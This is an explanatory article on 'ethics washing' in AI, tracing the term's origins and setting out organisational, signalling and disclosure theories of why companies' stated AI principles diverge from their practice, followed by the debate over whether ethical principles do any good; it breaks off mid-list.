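# Ethics washing in AI and research ethics: how performative ethics arises and how it might be detected

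## What ethics washing means and where the term came from

Ethics washing is the practice of signalling a commitment to ethics while acting in ways that do not sufficiently match it. The usual example is a technology company that publishes ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), appoints a board to oversee them, and continues building the same products on the same schedule. Critics have also accused governments and universities of ethics washing, and the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, defines it broadly enough to include individuals. AI researchers can engage in it too. Many must now write about the ethics of their own work before they can publish it, and an author can write a conscientious paragraph about a project in which ethical reflection played no part.

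Ethics signalling is any public act that advertises ethical commitment, such as publishing a page of principles, setting up an ethics board, including an ethics statement in a paper, or issuing a press release about a newly hired ethicist. Signalling is not wrong in itself, since organisations with sincere commitments also need to state them. It becomes a problem, according to the case study of OpenAI in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), when ethics serves the company's reputation but no longer constrains its actions, and its real decisions depend on product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships.

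### A signal plus a mismatch

There is less agreement about what has to go wrong beyond the signal. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) reviews the definitions in circulation. In April 2024 the academic database Web of Science listed only 20 English-language documents with the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords, and 15 of those defined it. The wordings vary, but all of them describe ethics washing as signalling about ethics combined with some intention or behaviour that does not sufficiently align with the signal.

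Some writers define ethics washing by a behaviour: an organisation makes false or exaggerated claims about its ethical record, or fails to do what its stated commitments require. *The emperor is naked* (Vică, Voinea and Uszkai, 2021), for instance, describes AI guidelines as a way of declaring allegiance to certain values without moving towards them. Others define it by a purpose, typically to gain good publicity or keep regulators away. The Carnegie Council's definition is of this second type, because "feigning" ethical consideration implies intent. Many writers mix the two.

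A dispute in Germany shows why it matters whether ethics washing is defined by intention or by behaviour. In early 2019 the Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook to found a centre for AI ethics. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger told a conference of university leaders that nobody believed the initiative was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the head of the new centre, replied that it had no obligations to Facebook and that the outcome is what counts for ethics, even if one doubts a company's motives. The two men were not really disagreeing about the facts. If intention defines ethics washing, an insincere donation qualifies even if the centre does excellent work, whereas a definition based on behaviour requires waiting to see what Facebook does.

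Biddle and colleagues focus on behaviour rather than intentions because they want to know how an outsider could tell whether an organisation is ethics washing, and an outsider can observe conduct but not motives. They do not claim that talk of intentions is illegitimate, only that it is of little use to an investigator. (It is also doubtful that a company of many thousands of people has one motive. The person who drafts the principles may be sincere while the person who approves the budget thinks of them as advertising.)

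Defining ethics washing by behaviour has drawbacks. An organisation full of well-meaning people is ethics washing if its ethics programme changes nothing, while a cynical one that keeps its promises purely for the publicity is not. Many people will find at least the first verdict harsh, since "washing" sounds like an accusation of deceit. It helps to separate finding a mismatch between what an organisation signals and what it does from the question of blame, which Biddle and colleagues leave open. The finding also does not depend on which ethical theory is true, because the organisation is judged against its own signal. If a company advertises only that it follows ethical values as far as the law requires, the test is whether it obeys the law, even if that seems a modest aim.

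Crossing the two elements, signal and conduct, gives four cases:

| | Conduct lives up to ethical commitments | Conduct falls well short |
|---|---|---|
| **Signals a commitment to ethics** | A kept commitment | Ethics washing |
| **Does not signal** | Quiet good conduct | Bad conduct, but not ethics washing |

The bottom right cell is the one that loose usage tends to forget. A firm that sells police a face-recognition system with a high error rate, and makes no ethical claims about it, may do a great deal of harm. It is still not ethics washing, because there is no signal for the conduct to contradict. (For the firms in the bottom row, "ethical commitments" can only mean ordinary standards of decency, as they have announced none of their own.)

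The table also shows a problem with the accusation. A company in the top right cell can escape it by behaving better or by keeping silent about ethics, and silence is easier. Critics who target only ethics washing therefore put pressure on companies that advertise their ethics but not on those that stay silent. Biddle and colleagues partly accept this asymmetry. They think a company that advertises its ethics takes on an obligation to answer critical questions about them in good faith, so a refusal to answer is some evidence of ethics washing, though further facts could defeat that evidence. They leave open what to infer when a company that never advertised its ethics refuses to answer.

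### How large a mismatch?

No organisation lives up to its principles completely, so the definition depends on the word "sufficiently", and nobody has yet said how much is sufficient. Biddle and colleagues put this problem outside the scope of their article, but in a note they suggest considering both the degree of misalignment and its effect on people. A small gap may amount only to exaggeration. When a developer overstates how strictly it tested a system for safety or bias, the result can be a false arrest, a deportation or a lost job, but in other cases hardly anyone is worse off.

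Suppose a company declares that an ethics team reviews every AI system before release, and the team in fact reviews 95 out of 100. The overstatement is small in degree, but its seriousness depends on which five systems the team missed. It is probably minor if they are recipe recommenders. It looks much worse if the company sold them to immigration authorities and skipped the review because a deadline was close. Biddle and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an ethics office holds real power in most situations but gives way when its principles become inconvenient, and they allow that the organisation may still be ethics washing.

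The two dimensions have no common scale, so it is unclear whether a large gap with trivial effects is worse than a slight one with grave effects, or whether the former counts as ethics washing at all. Degree is also hard to measure when the commitment is vague. An investigator can count how many systems went through a promised review, but can't measure how far a company has strayed from "valuing fairness". Two careful investigators could therefore agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about whether it is ethics washing, and any figure for how common the practice is will depend on the threshold used.

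### From greenwashing to ethics washing

The term "ethics washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the planet without mentioning that the hotels would save on laundry. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) contains an early printed use of "ethics washing" and credits it in a note to Chris Marsden, speaking at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Others may well have used it earlier.

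Wagner objected more to ethics replacing law than to broken promises. In Wagner's account, policy makers agreed that something had to be done about technology but could not or would not regulate it, so they settled on ethics as an easier alternative. One example is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the fact that DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Another is the European Commission's plan to derive ethics guidelines for AI from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be implemented if it wanted companies to respect them. Presenting them as guidelines turns rights that people can already claim in court into unenforceable aspirations.

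Wagner did not conclude that ethics is useless, and proposed six minimum conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously. Its makers should:

- involve outside stakeholders early and regularly;
- provide for independent external oversight;
- make transparent how and why they reach decisions;
- keep a stable list of standards and justify the selection;
- not let ethics replace fundamental or human rights;
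- state how their commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

By Wagner's reckoning, neither DeepMind's efforts nor the Commission's met many of them.

The term became widely known in 2019 through Metzinger, who sat on the High-Level Expert Group that wrote those guidelines for the Commission. *Digital ethicswashing*, a systematic literature review by Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), identifies Metzinger's criticism as the point at which the practice became an issue. In slides from that March, Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace policy making and regulation. When the guidelines came out in April, Metzinger called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best text in the world on the subject, in a newspaper article excerpted at length in Business & Human Rights Resource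 Centre's *Expert commentary*.

Klöver and Fanta interviewed several members of the group for *No red lines*. Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies and another three from lobbying associations; four were specialists in ethics. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Their candidates included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and automated identification by face recognition. Industry members pressed the group to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" remained in the final version.

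This is good evidence that companies weakened the text, although most of it comes from two dissatisfied members, Metzinger and the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, and the lobbyist whom Pachl named declined to comment. Academics were behind at least one cut, a section on long-term risks that was removed after two of them threatened to withdraw from the group over it. The evidence that anyone deliberately used the guidelines to delay legislation is weaker. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the guidelines in time. This suited the companies, but Metzinger's definition requires that delay be the purpose of the guidelines and not just an effect. The EU did eventually pass a binding law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, so the guidelines did not replace regulation there, though they may have affected its timing.

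Metzinger's definition does not mention broken commitments, so a company could honour every one of its principles and still be ethics washing if it published them to hold off legislation. Under the behavioural definition, that company would not be ethics washing. Much of the confusion around the term arises because people coined it to describe the avoidance of law, but most now use it for a gap between what organisations say and what they do. Journalists were already using it in the newer sense by the end of 2019, when Google's short-lived AI advisory council became their standard example.

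### Neighbouring terms

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who also belonged to the expert group, tried to sort out these practices by naming each one. Floridi uses "ethics lobbying" for exploiting ethics to delay or weaken good legislation, and "bluewashing" for making misleading claims about one's digital ethics. Neither term has replaced "ethics washing", but two others from the same list are often used.

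"Ethics shopping" means choosing and mixing principles from the many sets on offer to justify what one already does. *Towards a shared Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics (EGE), had earlier used the term differently, for moving AI development to regions with lower ethical standards. "Ethics shirking" means doing less ethical work in a given setting the less one expects to gain from it there, for example where institutions are weak and nobody is likely to complain. Shopping makes ethics washing easier, because a company that picks its principles to fit its conduct need never visibly break them, whereas shirking requires no show of ethics.

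Definitions also differ on the role of ethicists. Schultz and colleagues describe ethics washing as creating an impression of ethical AI without substantive ethical theory, argument or application, or without involving ethicists. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, uses the term for commercial actors co-opting ethicists. The involvement of ethicists therefore neither proves nor rules out ethics washing.

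*AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines AI washing, a different deception, as exaggerating or falsely advertising the use of AI in a product, service or strategy, as when a company relabels a simple rule-based program "AI-powered". Safetywashing means presenting work as a contribution to AI safety when it contributes little. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raised this suspicion about the benchmarks that developers use to measure safety.

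### Statements, reviews and questionnaires

When a researcher rather than a company is suspected of ethics washing, the signals are smaller and more routine. The most visible is the ethics statement, also called a broader impact statement, which is a passage in a research paper on the work's ethical issues or its likely effects on society. Researchers who develop a new method for recognising faces might write that police could misuse it and that they tested it on people of several ethnic groups. The claim about testing reports something they did, while the warning about misuse takes almost no effort to write.

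In an ethics review, someone other than the researchers checks the work for ethical problems. This can happen beforehand, as when a university committee reads the plan for an experiment on human subjects and asks for changes, or afterwards, as when a conference's reviewers raise concerns about a finished paper. Unlike an ethics statement written just before the deadline, a review can change what researchers do. But "our ethics board approved this study" is also a way to signal that the research is ethical, and how reliable that signal is depends on what the board examined.

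A self-report instrument is a questionnaire in which people describe or rate their own attitudes or conduct. A typical item might be "I regularly consider who could be harmed by my research", with answers from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Psychologists use such instruments widely, and some, such as REFLECT and SPERET, are designed for the ethics of researchers. Their weakness is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Someone who rarely thinks about harm can still circle 5, and has more reason to do so if a supervisor or funder will see the score.

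## Theories of why stated principles and practice come apart

Some organisations that fall short of their stated ethics are lying. But sociologists and economists have described several ways an organisation's practice can diverge from its stated principles without anyone lying. Most of these theories are older than AI ethics and were developed with schools, job applicants and polluting companies in mind, so applying them to AI takes some care.

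### Decoupling

Decoupling is the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its daily work. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that modern organisations often adopt departments, programmes and written procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. The usual explanation for having so many of these formal structures was that they help to coordinate complicated work, but researchers kept finding organisations in which people broke the rules, nobody carried out the decisions, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything.

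Institutional theorists use the word "myths" for shared expectations about how an organisation should be set up, which people take for granted whether or not they work. A company puts up No Smoking signs, even if it never enforces them, because it would look negligent without them. It commissions economic forecasts that perhaps nobody reads, and if the plan fails, the managers can show investors that they followed a prudent procedure. Organisations with the expected structures gain legitimacy, which brings loans, donations and some protection from scrutiny. An AI company can gain the same legitimacy from an ethics board, whatever the board does.

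Problems arise when an organization applies its formal structure to its actual work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and money spent on appearances does nothing for production. The rules can also conflict because they come from different parts of society. For example, a company's fairness policy might require developers to check how a system treats each ethnic group, while its privacy policy forbids them to record anyone's ethnicity.

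Meyer and Rowan consider four flawed ways for an organisation to handle a conflict between the structures it is expected to adopt and its actual work. If it refuses to adopt the structures, it loses legitimacy. If it follows them to the letter and shuts out other demands, it will soon disappoint its staff and clients. Admitting that the structures don't fit the work destroys their value, and promising reform concedes that the current structures are inadequate. The stable solution is to keep the structures without letting them govern the work. Managers delegate to professionals and avoid looking closely at what they do, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Goals become vague or shift from results to activities. For example, a hospital aims to treat patients rather than cure them.

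Such an organisation is held together by the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith. At an AI company, for example, a lawyer might draft ethical principles and believe in them. The engineers assume that the ethics team would object if anything were wrong with the product, and the ethics team assumes that the engineers would report any concerns. Everyone is sincere, but nobody has checked the product. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent". They add that it may even be the best way to get people to do their best, since those who commit themselves to the façade also work informally behind it to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations do better or worse overall.

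If Meyer and Rowan are right, organisations in the same field should have similar structures but quite different practices. They should also make elaborate displays of confidence and be reluctant to evaluate results. Outsiders often share this reluctance; trustees and accrediting agencies, for instance, tend to take credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan expect structure and work to stay closer together where customers can easily judge the output. This suggests that an AI company could follow its formal policies closely on performance but not on fairness, because users quickly notice if a translation program doesn't work but can't easily tell whether a hiring program is fair.

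### Symbolic structures under vague laws

The sociologist Lauren Edelman applied similar ideas to law. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises her 1992 article, the American Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define "discrimination". Employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their compliance. They responded by creating internal structures that serve as symbols of attention to law, according to the abstract of a later research grant of Edelman's in the database Grantome. Examples would be an equal-opportunity office or a grievance procedure. When the requirements are unclear, a visible office is a relatively safe way for an employer to show that it is trying to comply.

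Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, identifies three conditions that favour symbolic compliance: an ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the law for organisations. Edelman also argues that managers' ideas of compliance spread between employers and eventually shape judges' decisions. Having the right procedure can then count as obeying the law, even if discrimination continues. Compliance structures are not necessarily useless, since the grant abstract leaves open whether they encourage employees to assert their legal rights, and an office set up for show may still hire someone who takes the job seriously.

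Edelman's work gives reason to doubt that legislation would end empty ethics programmes, even if Wagner was right to complain that ethics was taking the place of law. A law that requires "fair" or "trustworthy" AI without saying how to measure it could produce symbolic structures of its own. In that case, we would expect new offices and procedures to multiply after the law passes, many of them modelled on the same lawyers' advice. Later, we would expect courts and regulators to start accepting these offices as evidence of compliance without asking about results.

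### Costly signals

Economists ask when an outsider should believe someone who knows more. One answer is to look for a costly signal, an act that is easier for a committed actor than for an uncommitted one, so that the outsider can tell them apart. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the logic for job applicants. An employer can see applicants' education but not how productive they will be. Suppose that some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and that *y* units of education cost the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, in money, time and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education, and 1 to everyone else.

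The less productive workers will skip education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1. The more productive ones will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is greater than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2, so the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive turns out to be correct, although education teaches them nothing in this model. If education cost everyone the same, all workers would make the same choice and the employer could not use education to tell them apart.

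Ethics signals can work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for commitment to ethics is worth 5 to any AI company and its absence 0. Publishing principles costs every company 1. A company can instead give a veto over its products to an ethics office, a unit charged with aligning its work with its stated values. The veto costs a committed company 3, because it would have dropped most of the blocked products anyway, and an uncommitted company 8, because it wanted to sell them.

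| Act | Net gain to a committed company, if believed | Net gain to an uncommitted company, if believed |
|---|---|---|
| **Publishing principles** | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| **Giving the ethics office a veto** | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

Readers can tell whether a company is committed to its stated principles by checking whether its ethics office has a veto, because only committed companies grant one. They can't tell from the principles alone, since uncommitted companies publish them too.

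Sensible readers would stop fully trusting principles that every company publishes. If half the companies are committed, the trust gained by publishing should be worth only about 2.5. That is still more than the 1 that publishing costs, so companies will keep publishing as long as readers think the worst of those that don't. The principles then mainly serve to avoid suspicion. Publishing stops being worthwhile only when fewer than one company in five is committed, because average trust is then worth less than 1.

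The example also shows why the absence of a costly signal is weak evidence that a company is uncommitted. If four companies in five are committed, publishing earns 4 and leaves a profit of 3, whereas the veto leaves only 2, so a committed company might reasonably decide against a veto. A costly signal can also stop distinguishing committed companies from uncommitted ones. If trust becomes worth 10, perhaps because governments start buying only from trusted companies, even an uncommitted company gains 2 by granting the veto.

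In practice, an outsider doesn't know these costs. A company that makes spell checkers might grant a veto cheaply because it has few products that anyone would want to block, which shows little about its commitment. A veto that the office never dares to use costs nobody anything. It is better to look for products that an ethics office has actually stopped than for the power to stop them. (How a department comes to hold real power is a separate question, which strategic contingency theory tries to answer.)

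None of this requires dishonesty. Spence points out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling, and may just find that education pays. A company can likewise publish principles because its customers ask for them and its competitors have them. Its managers may sincerely approve of the principles and only later discover that they aren't willing to give up a profitable product to follow them.

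Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Large AI companies often make public promises, and breaking one could make the next less believable. This makes even a promise that takes little effort somewhat credible, if somebody notices when the company breaks it.

### Cheap talk

Publishing principles takes at least a little work, whereas cheap talk takes none and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose response affects them both. In the model, the sender reports only the rough range in which the truth lies.

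Another invented example shows why. A company knows how thoroughly it tests its systems, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. A regulator wants to trust the company as much as it deserves, but the company wants 10 points more. The regulator can't believe an exact score, because the company would inflate it. But it can still learn something from the words "basic" and "thorough" if the dividing line between them is at 30. The regulator then assumes a score of 15, the middle of the lower range, when it hears "basic", and 65 when it hears "thorough". A company with a true score of 30 would like the regulator to believe 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two words. Companies below 30 do better with "basic" and those above it with "thorough". If companies want 25 or more points of undeserved trust, the dividing line falls to zero and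 they all say "thorough".

Companies may use vague words like "responsible" because they can't credibly say more when they have an interest in exaggerating, rather than as a trick. Crawford and Sobel also showed that talk can become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are identical, while talk is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. An observer should therefore expect a company to be more candid with job applicants, who may quit if they feel misled, than with legislators whose rules it hopes to avoid.

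### Disclosure under threat of audit

Companies also make claims that outsiders can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists usually model these differently from cheap talk, by assuming that the sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. "We care about fairness" is cheap talk, but outsiders can verify the claim "our system passed this bias test." The company may still not mention a test that the system failed.

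In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) model greenwash, which they define as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad news, so as to create an overly positive image. One of their examples is a voluntary American programme for reporting greenhouse gases, which let electricity companies report successful projects without giving their total emissions. Participants reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their emissions rose. The emissions of companies outside the programme fell.

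In the model, a company has two activities, and each succeeds with probability *r*. Before the company reports, its manager learns the outcome of each activity with probability *θ*. Investors then value the company based on what the manager discloses and what they suspect. If the company reports only a success, an activist investigates and may find that the company also knew about a failure. In that case, the activist punishes the company for concealing the failure, not for the failure itself.

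The interesting case is a manager who knows of one success and one failure, and can report both, report only the success, or say nothing. If there is no penalty, the manager always greenwashes. With a small expected penalty, the choice depends on what investors already expect:

- A company with poor prospects reports both outcomes. The success is welcome news, and investors expected failures anyway.
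- A company with middling prospects reports only the success. It has a lot to gain from the good news and a lot to lose from the bad.
- A company with excellent prospects says nothing, because investors already expect success and a failure would disappoint them.

As the expected penalty rises, fewer companies greenwash, and none do once it reaches the difference in value between a success and a failure. Some of the former greenwashers then disclose everything, but others disclose nothing. With a penalty this high, a company with a mixed record discloses nothing if *r* is greater than 1/(2 − *θ*).

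How much the manager knows affects whether the company reports its failures. Suppose a company has two activities, each with an 80% chance of success, and a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. If the manager learns only half of the outcomes, the cut-off is 0.67. The company's success rate is above it, so a manager who knows of one success and one failure reports neither. Investors can't tell whether the manager is hiding something or just doesn't know, so they value the silent company at about 1.27, and reporting both outcomes would lower that to 1. If the manager learns 90% of the outcomes, the cut-off rises to 0.91. Investors are then more suspicious of silence and value the silent company at only about 0.57, so the manager reports both.

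In Lyon and Maxwell's model, campaigns against greenwashing should work best on "informed browns", companies that perform badly and know it, which respond by disclosing more. "Uninformed greens", good companies with patchy knowledge of their own record, may fall silent instead. A law that compels disclosure would prevent this silence. Better internal monitoring makes silence less attractive, but a company in this model gains nothing by adopting it, because it loses the excuse of ignorance. An AI company could have a similar reason not to test for bias, though Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that monitoring has benefits outside their model, such as better control of the business.

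The evidence for the model is suggestive but not very strong. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues. Lyon and Maxwell interpret this as risky companies disclosing more under scrutiny, but the extra pages did not necessarily contain more bad news and could have been filled with greenwashing. A 2016 study by Marquis and colleagues fits the model more closely. *Mapping the greenwashing research landscape* (Forliano, Battisti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found companies with poor environmental performance less likely to disclose selectively.

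Researchers have also found that some companies understate their environmental achievements, a practice they call "greenhushing" or "brownwashing". In the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, Lyon concludes from a later study that companies tailor what they say to whoever is watching them most closely. Growing companies and those seeking regulatory approval for new projects were more likely to greenwash. All of this evidence concerns environmental claims, not AI ethics, and researchers can often check environmental claims against a company's emissions.

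### Machinewashing

Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, adapted research on greenwashing to AI. They use "machinewashing" to mean a strategy of misleading people about ethical AI through words or actions. Their model begins with the pressures on a company, such as uncertain regulation, activists, the media and competitors, followed by what the company wants (reputation, legitimacy, continued control of its data and algorithms), how it misleads people, and what results. Many of the methods are familiar from greenwashing, including vague claims, misleading images, omissions, symbolic ethics boards and lobbying. A company can also mislead people with AI itself, for example by letting a chatbot pass for a human or by quietly changing a system's purpose in a software update.

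Seele and Schultz expect machinewashing to be harder to detect than greenwashing. Unlike an oil spill, a biased algorithm may leave no visible trace. Inspectors can visit a factory, but outsiders usually need a company's cooperation to examine its code, and the code may change afterwards. There were also few AI watchdog organisations when their article was written.

The model is more useful as a catalogue than as an explanation. It covers everything from deepfakes to the jargon in privacy policies, so it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it. It also treats machinewashing as deliberate, even though Seele and Schultz recommend studying it with the theory of decoupling, which does not require intent. Researchers on greenwashing also disagree about intent. According to Forliano and colleagues, some scholars reserve the term for cases with a clear intent to deceive.

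The theory that companies use ethics to keep regulators away is more testable, because it predicts that such a company will spend on its ethics programme and on lobbying against strict rules at the same time. Seele and Schultz suggest studying how the two budgets are related. They did not do this themselves, and described the research so far as largely conceptual.

In their later review, Schultz and colleagues grouped the literature into five themes: ethics washing, "ethics bashing", policymaking and regulation, watchdogs, and academia. They also proposed a framework of process, perception and outcome, which covers how ethics washing works, how people perceive it and what results from it. Perception matters because ethics washing can lead critics to see all of AI ethics as trivial. Some go on to dismiss ethics altogether, which is called "ethics bashing". In the invented example about publishing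 principles, this would lower the trust that any company earns, even a committed one.

Seele and Schultz say that whether a claim is deceptive depends partly on how its audience interprets it. On this view, a company could start or stop machinewashing without changing its claims or its conduct, just because its audience became more or less sceptical. An investigator would do better to record public perceptions separately from any mismatch between the company's claims and its conduct.

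### Where the predictions conflict

The theories disagree about whether an ethics office is evidence of good conduct. On Spence's account, companies that accept a structure that places a real burden on them should behave better than those that don't. Meyer and Rowan expect companies to adopt similar structures whatever they do in practice. Both could be right if job titles and advisory boards are easy to adopt but binding vetoes are a serious burden. A researcher could test this by comparing companies whose ethics offices look alike on paper but differ in their power to stop a product. If conduct is no better where the office has that power, that would be evidence against the signalling account.

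The theories also disagree about the effects of scrutiny. Lyon and Maxwell predict that a greater threat of punishment will reduce greenwashing, so after a scandal companies should either admit more failures or make fewer claims. Meyer and Rowan would expect more committees and more inspections of paperwork, because a real inspection might expose the gap between policy and practice. They disagree partly because Lyon and Maxwell assume that an activist has some chance of obtaining hard proof, while Meyer and Rowan assume that outsiders would often rather not look. For AI systems that outsiders cannot examine, Meyer and Rowan's prediction seems more likely to hold.

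The theories also differ on what a company's silence implies. In the example about publishing principles, readers treat a silent company as uncommitted. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a silent company could be better than average but not know its own record well enough to risk talking about it. Meyer and Rowan would expect few companies to stay silent for long in a field where everyone else has principles, because the omission would look negligent.

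Internal documents could help distinguish deliberate machinewashing from decoupling. A company that is machinewashing might describe its ethics programme in them as a way to keep regulators away. In a decoupled company, the documents could be full of sincere concern but contain no record that anyone acted on it.

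## The philosophical dispute over whether ethical principles can do any good

Principles that an organisation ignores for any of these reasons are not necessarily useless. Some critics think ethical principles do harm because governments accept them in place of laws. Others think principles can work only if they are backed by professional duties and penalties. Defenders reply that the critics have mistaken corporate publicity for ethics, or that even insincere principles give the public a standard to hold a company to.

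### Principles in place of laws

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes the bluntest case against principles. Munn uses "ethics" to mean only sets of principles, not moral philosophy. Terms such as "fairness" are so contested that a company can define them to fit a product it has already designed. The oil and gas industry, for example, describes its use of AI as promoting sustainability. The developers who should apply the principles learned little ethics at university, and they work in an industry that Munn considers unethical, citing its record of sexism and racism. A company that breaks its principles faces no penalty.

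Munn argues that principles are dangerous as well as a waste of effort, partly because they draw money and expertise away from better work, and partly because, much as Wagner had argued, they reduce the pressure on legislators. Laws take years to draft, pass and enforce. Meanwhile, companies can point to their ethics programmes and carry on without lawsuits or fines.

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, compares technology companies to the biologists who organised a conference at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s. Calls for more public participation in decisions about genetic engineering had alarmed these biologists. The organisers kept the most controversial applications, biological warfare and human genetic engineering, off the agenda. The participants treated the rest as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss, hoping to convince politicians that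 biologists could govern themselves. Green argues that technology companies similarly reduce questions about power and profit to the choices of individual engineers and to fixable biases in algorithms.

This argument assumes that companies hope to hold off laws and that principles help them do it. There is decent evidence for the first claim. Green cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley in which people at ethics events routinely presented ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government regulation. The evidence for the second claim is much thinner. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, claims only that companies' commitments give policy makers a reason not to regulate, and a government that dislikes regulation can usually find another reason. Nobody knows, for instance, whether the EU would have passed its AI Act sooner without the expert group's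 guidelines.

Munn's claim about wasted resources is also hard to assess. It assumes a "zero-sum world", but Munn gives no figures for what principles cost or for what companies would otherwise do with the money. (A company that dropped its ethics programme might spend the savings on advertising.)

Munn would prefer work on "AI justice", such as consulting migrants and other groups that are harmed most by AI but rarely have a say in it, along with narrower work on accuracy, documentation and auditing. But "justice" is at least as contested as "fairness". And in one of the auditing frameworks that Munn recommends, developers check at each stage how well their work matches the organisation's principles, so the organisation needs to have some. Vague terms are also less of an obstacle than Munn suggests, since a guideline can require a company to choose a definition. If the maker of a hiring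 program has to publish the measure of fairness it uses, people who prefer a different measure can object to that specific choice.

Gijs van Maanen, a researcher at Tilburg, puts more of the blame on ethics itself. According to *Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI* (2023), a reply to van Maanen, the argument is that ethics is too malleable and has too many rival theories to resist abuse by technology companies, so ethicists end up enabling ethics shopping and ethics washing. Van Maanen's remedy is to "repoliticise" ethics. The reply questions whether ethics is the problem and whether repoliticising it is the best solution. Both doubts are reasonable. Law is also malleable, and lawyers have rival theories of how to interpret it, but a court eventually settles on one interpretation and enforces it. Political language may also be no harder for companies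 to borrow than ethical language.

### What medicine has and AI lacks

Mittelstadt's own argument is narrower. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles or similar statements for AI, and many had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. The resemblance lent them credibility, because principles have had influence in medicine. But AI development lacks the common aims, professional history, proven methods of putting principles into practice, and accountability that medical principles rely on.

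Suppose a hospital wants to discharge a patient early to free a bed. The doctor has a duty to the patient, whose health the hospital also exists to promote. The doctor can draw on a long tradition of what good doctors do, and ask an ethics committee what "avoid harm" means for this patient. If the doctor is negligent, the patient can sue and a medical board can withdraw the doctor's licence. Now suppose a manager tells an engineer to release a credit-scoring program before anyone has tested it for bias. The company's main duty is to its shareholders, not to the people it scores. Its developers come from many disciplines with no shared tradition, and have no proven way to turn "be fair" into a design. A professional body can at most expel a member who breaks its code, and the expelled member can go on working.

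Mittelstadt does not conclude that principles are worthless. He says AI ethics would succeed if it led to a regulatory framework that gives developers clear duties towards users and the people whose data they process. One proposal is to license the developers of high-risk systems, starting with products such as face recognition for the police.

The history of medicine supports the claim that principles alone are not enough. The American Medical Association had a code by 1847, and the Nuremberg Code set out rules for human experiments in 1947. Yet the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated, continued until 1972. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the scandal. The same history suggests that medicine built up its safeguards slowly, and AI in 2019 may just have been young. Mittelstadt accepts that stronger standards could come,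 but expects them to be harder to write for AI, because large teams build the systems and may never learn the effects of their decisions. Medicine may also be too demanding a comparison. Civil engineers have no patients and mostly work for paying clients, but building codes and licensing still constrain them.

A more basic objection is that AI development may not need a professional ethics at all. O'Hara (2026), in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*, calls AI ethics a growing cottage industry and remarks that there are no ethics of printing or hammers. Mittelstadt, however, argues that it is odd to license doctors and other experts but not the developers who build systems to assist or replace them.

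### Ethics bashing

At a conference in 2018, the human rights expert Philip Alston joked about wanting to "strangle ethics". In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) thinks such ethics bashing repeats the companies' mistake of equating ethics with things like ethics boards and self-regulation schemes. People who make this mistake treat philosophy as a public relations tool, a rival to law and political organising, or an academic pastime with no bearing on practical problems.

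Bietti's main point is that the critics are doing moral philosophy themselves. Anyone who asks whether a company should stop selling face recognition is asking a moral question, and the reasons matter because they lead to different policies. In a later version of the article, in the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), Bietti works through several reasons why surveillance might be wrong:

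- If people who know they are under surveillance censor themselves and develop less freely, some tracking may still be acceptable, provided that it opens up worthwhile opportunities and everyone shares in them.
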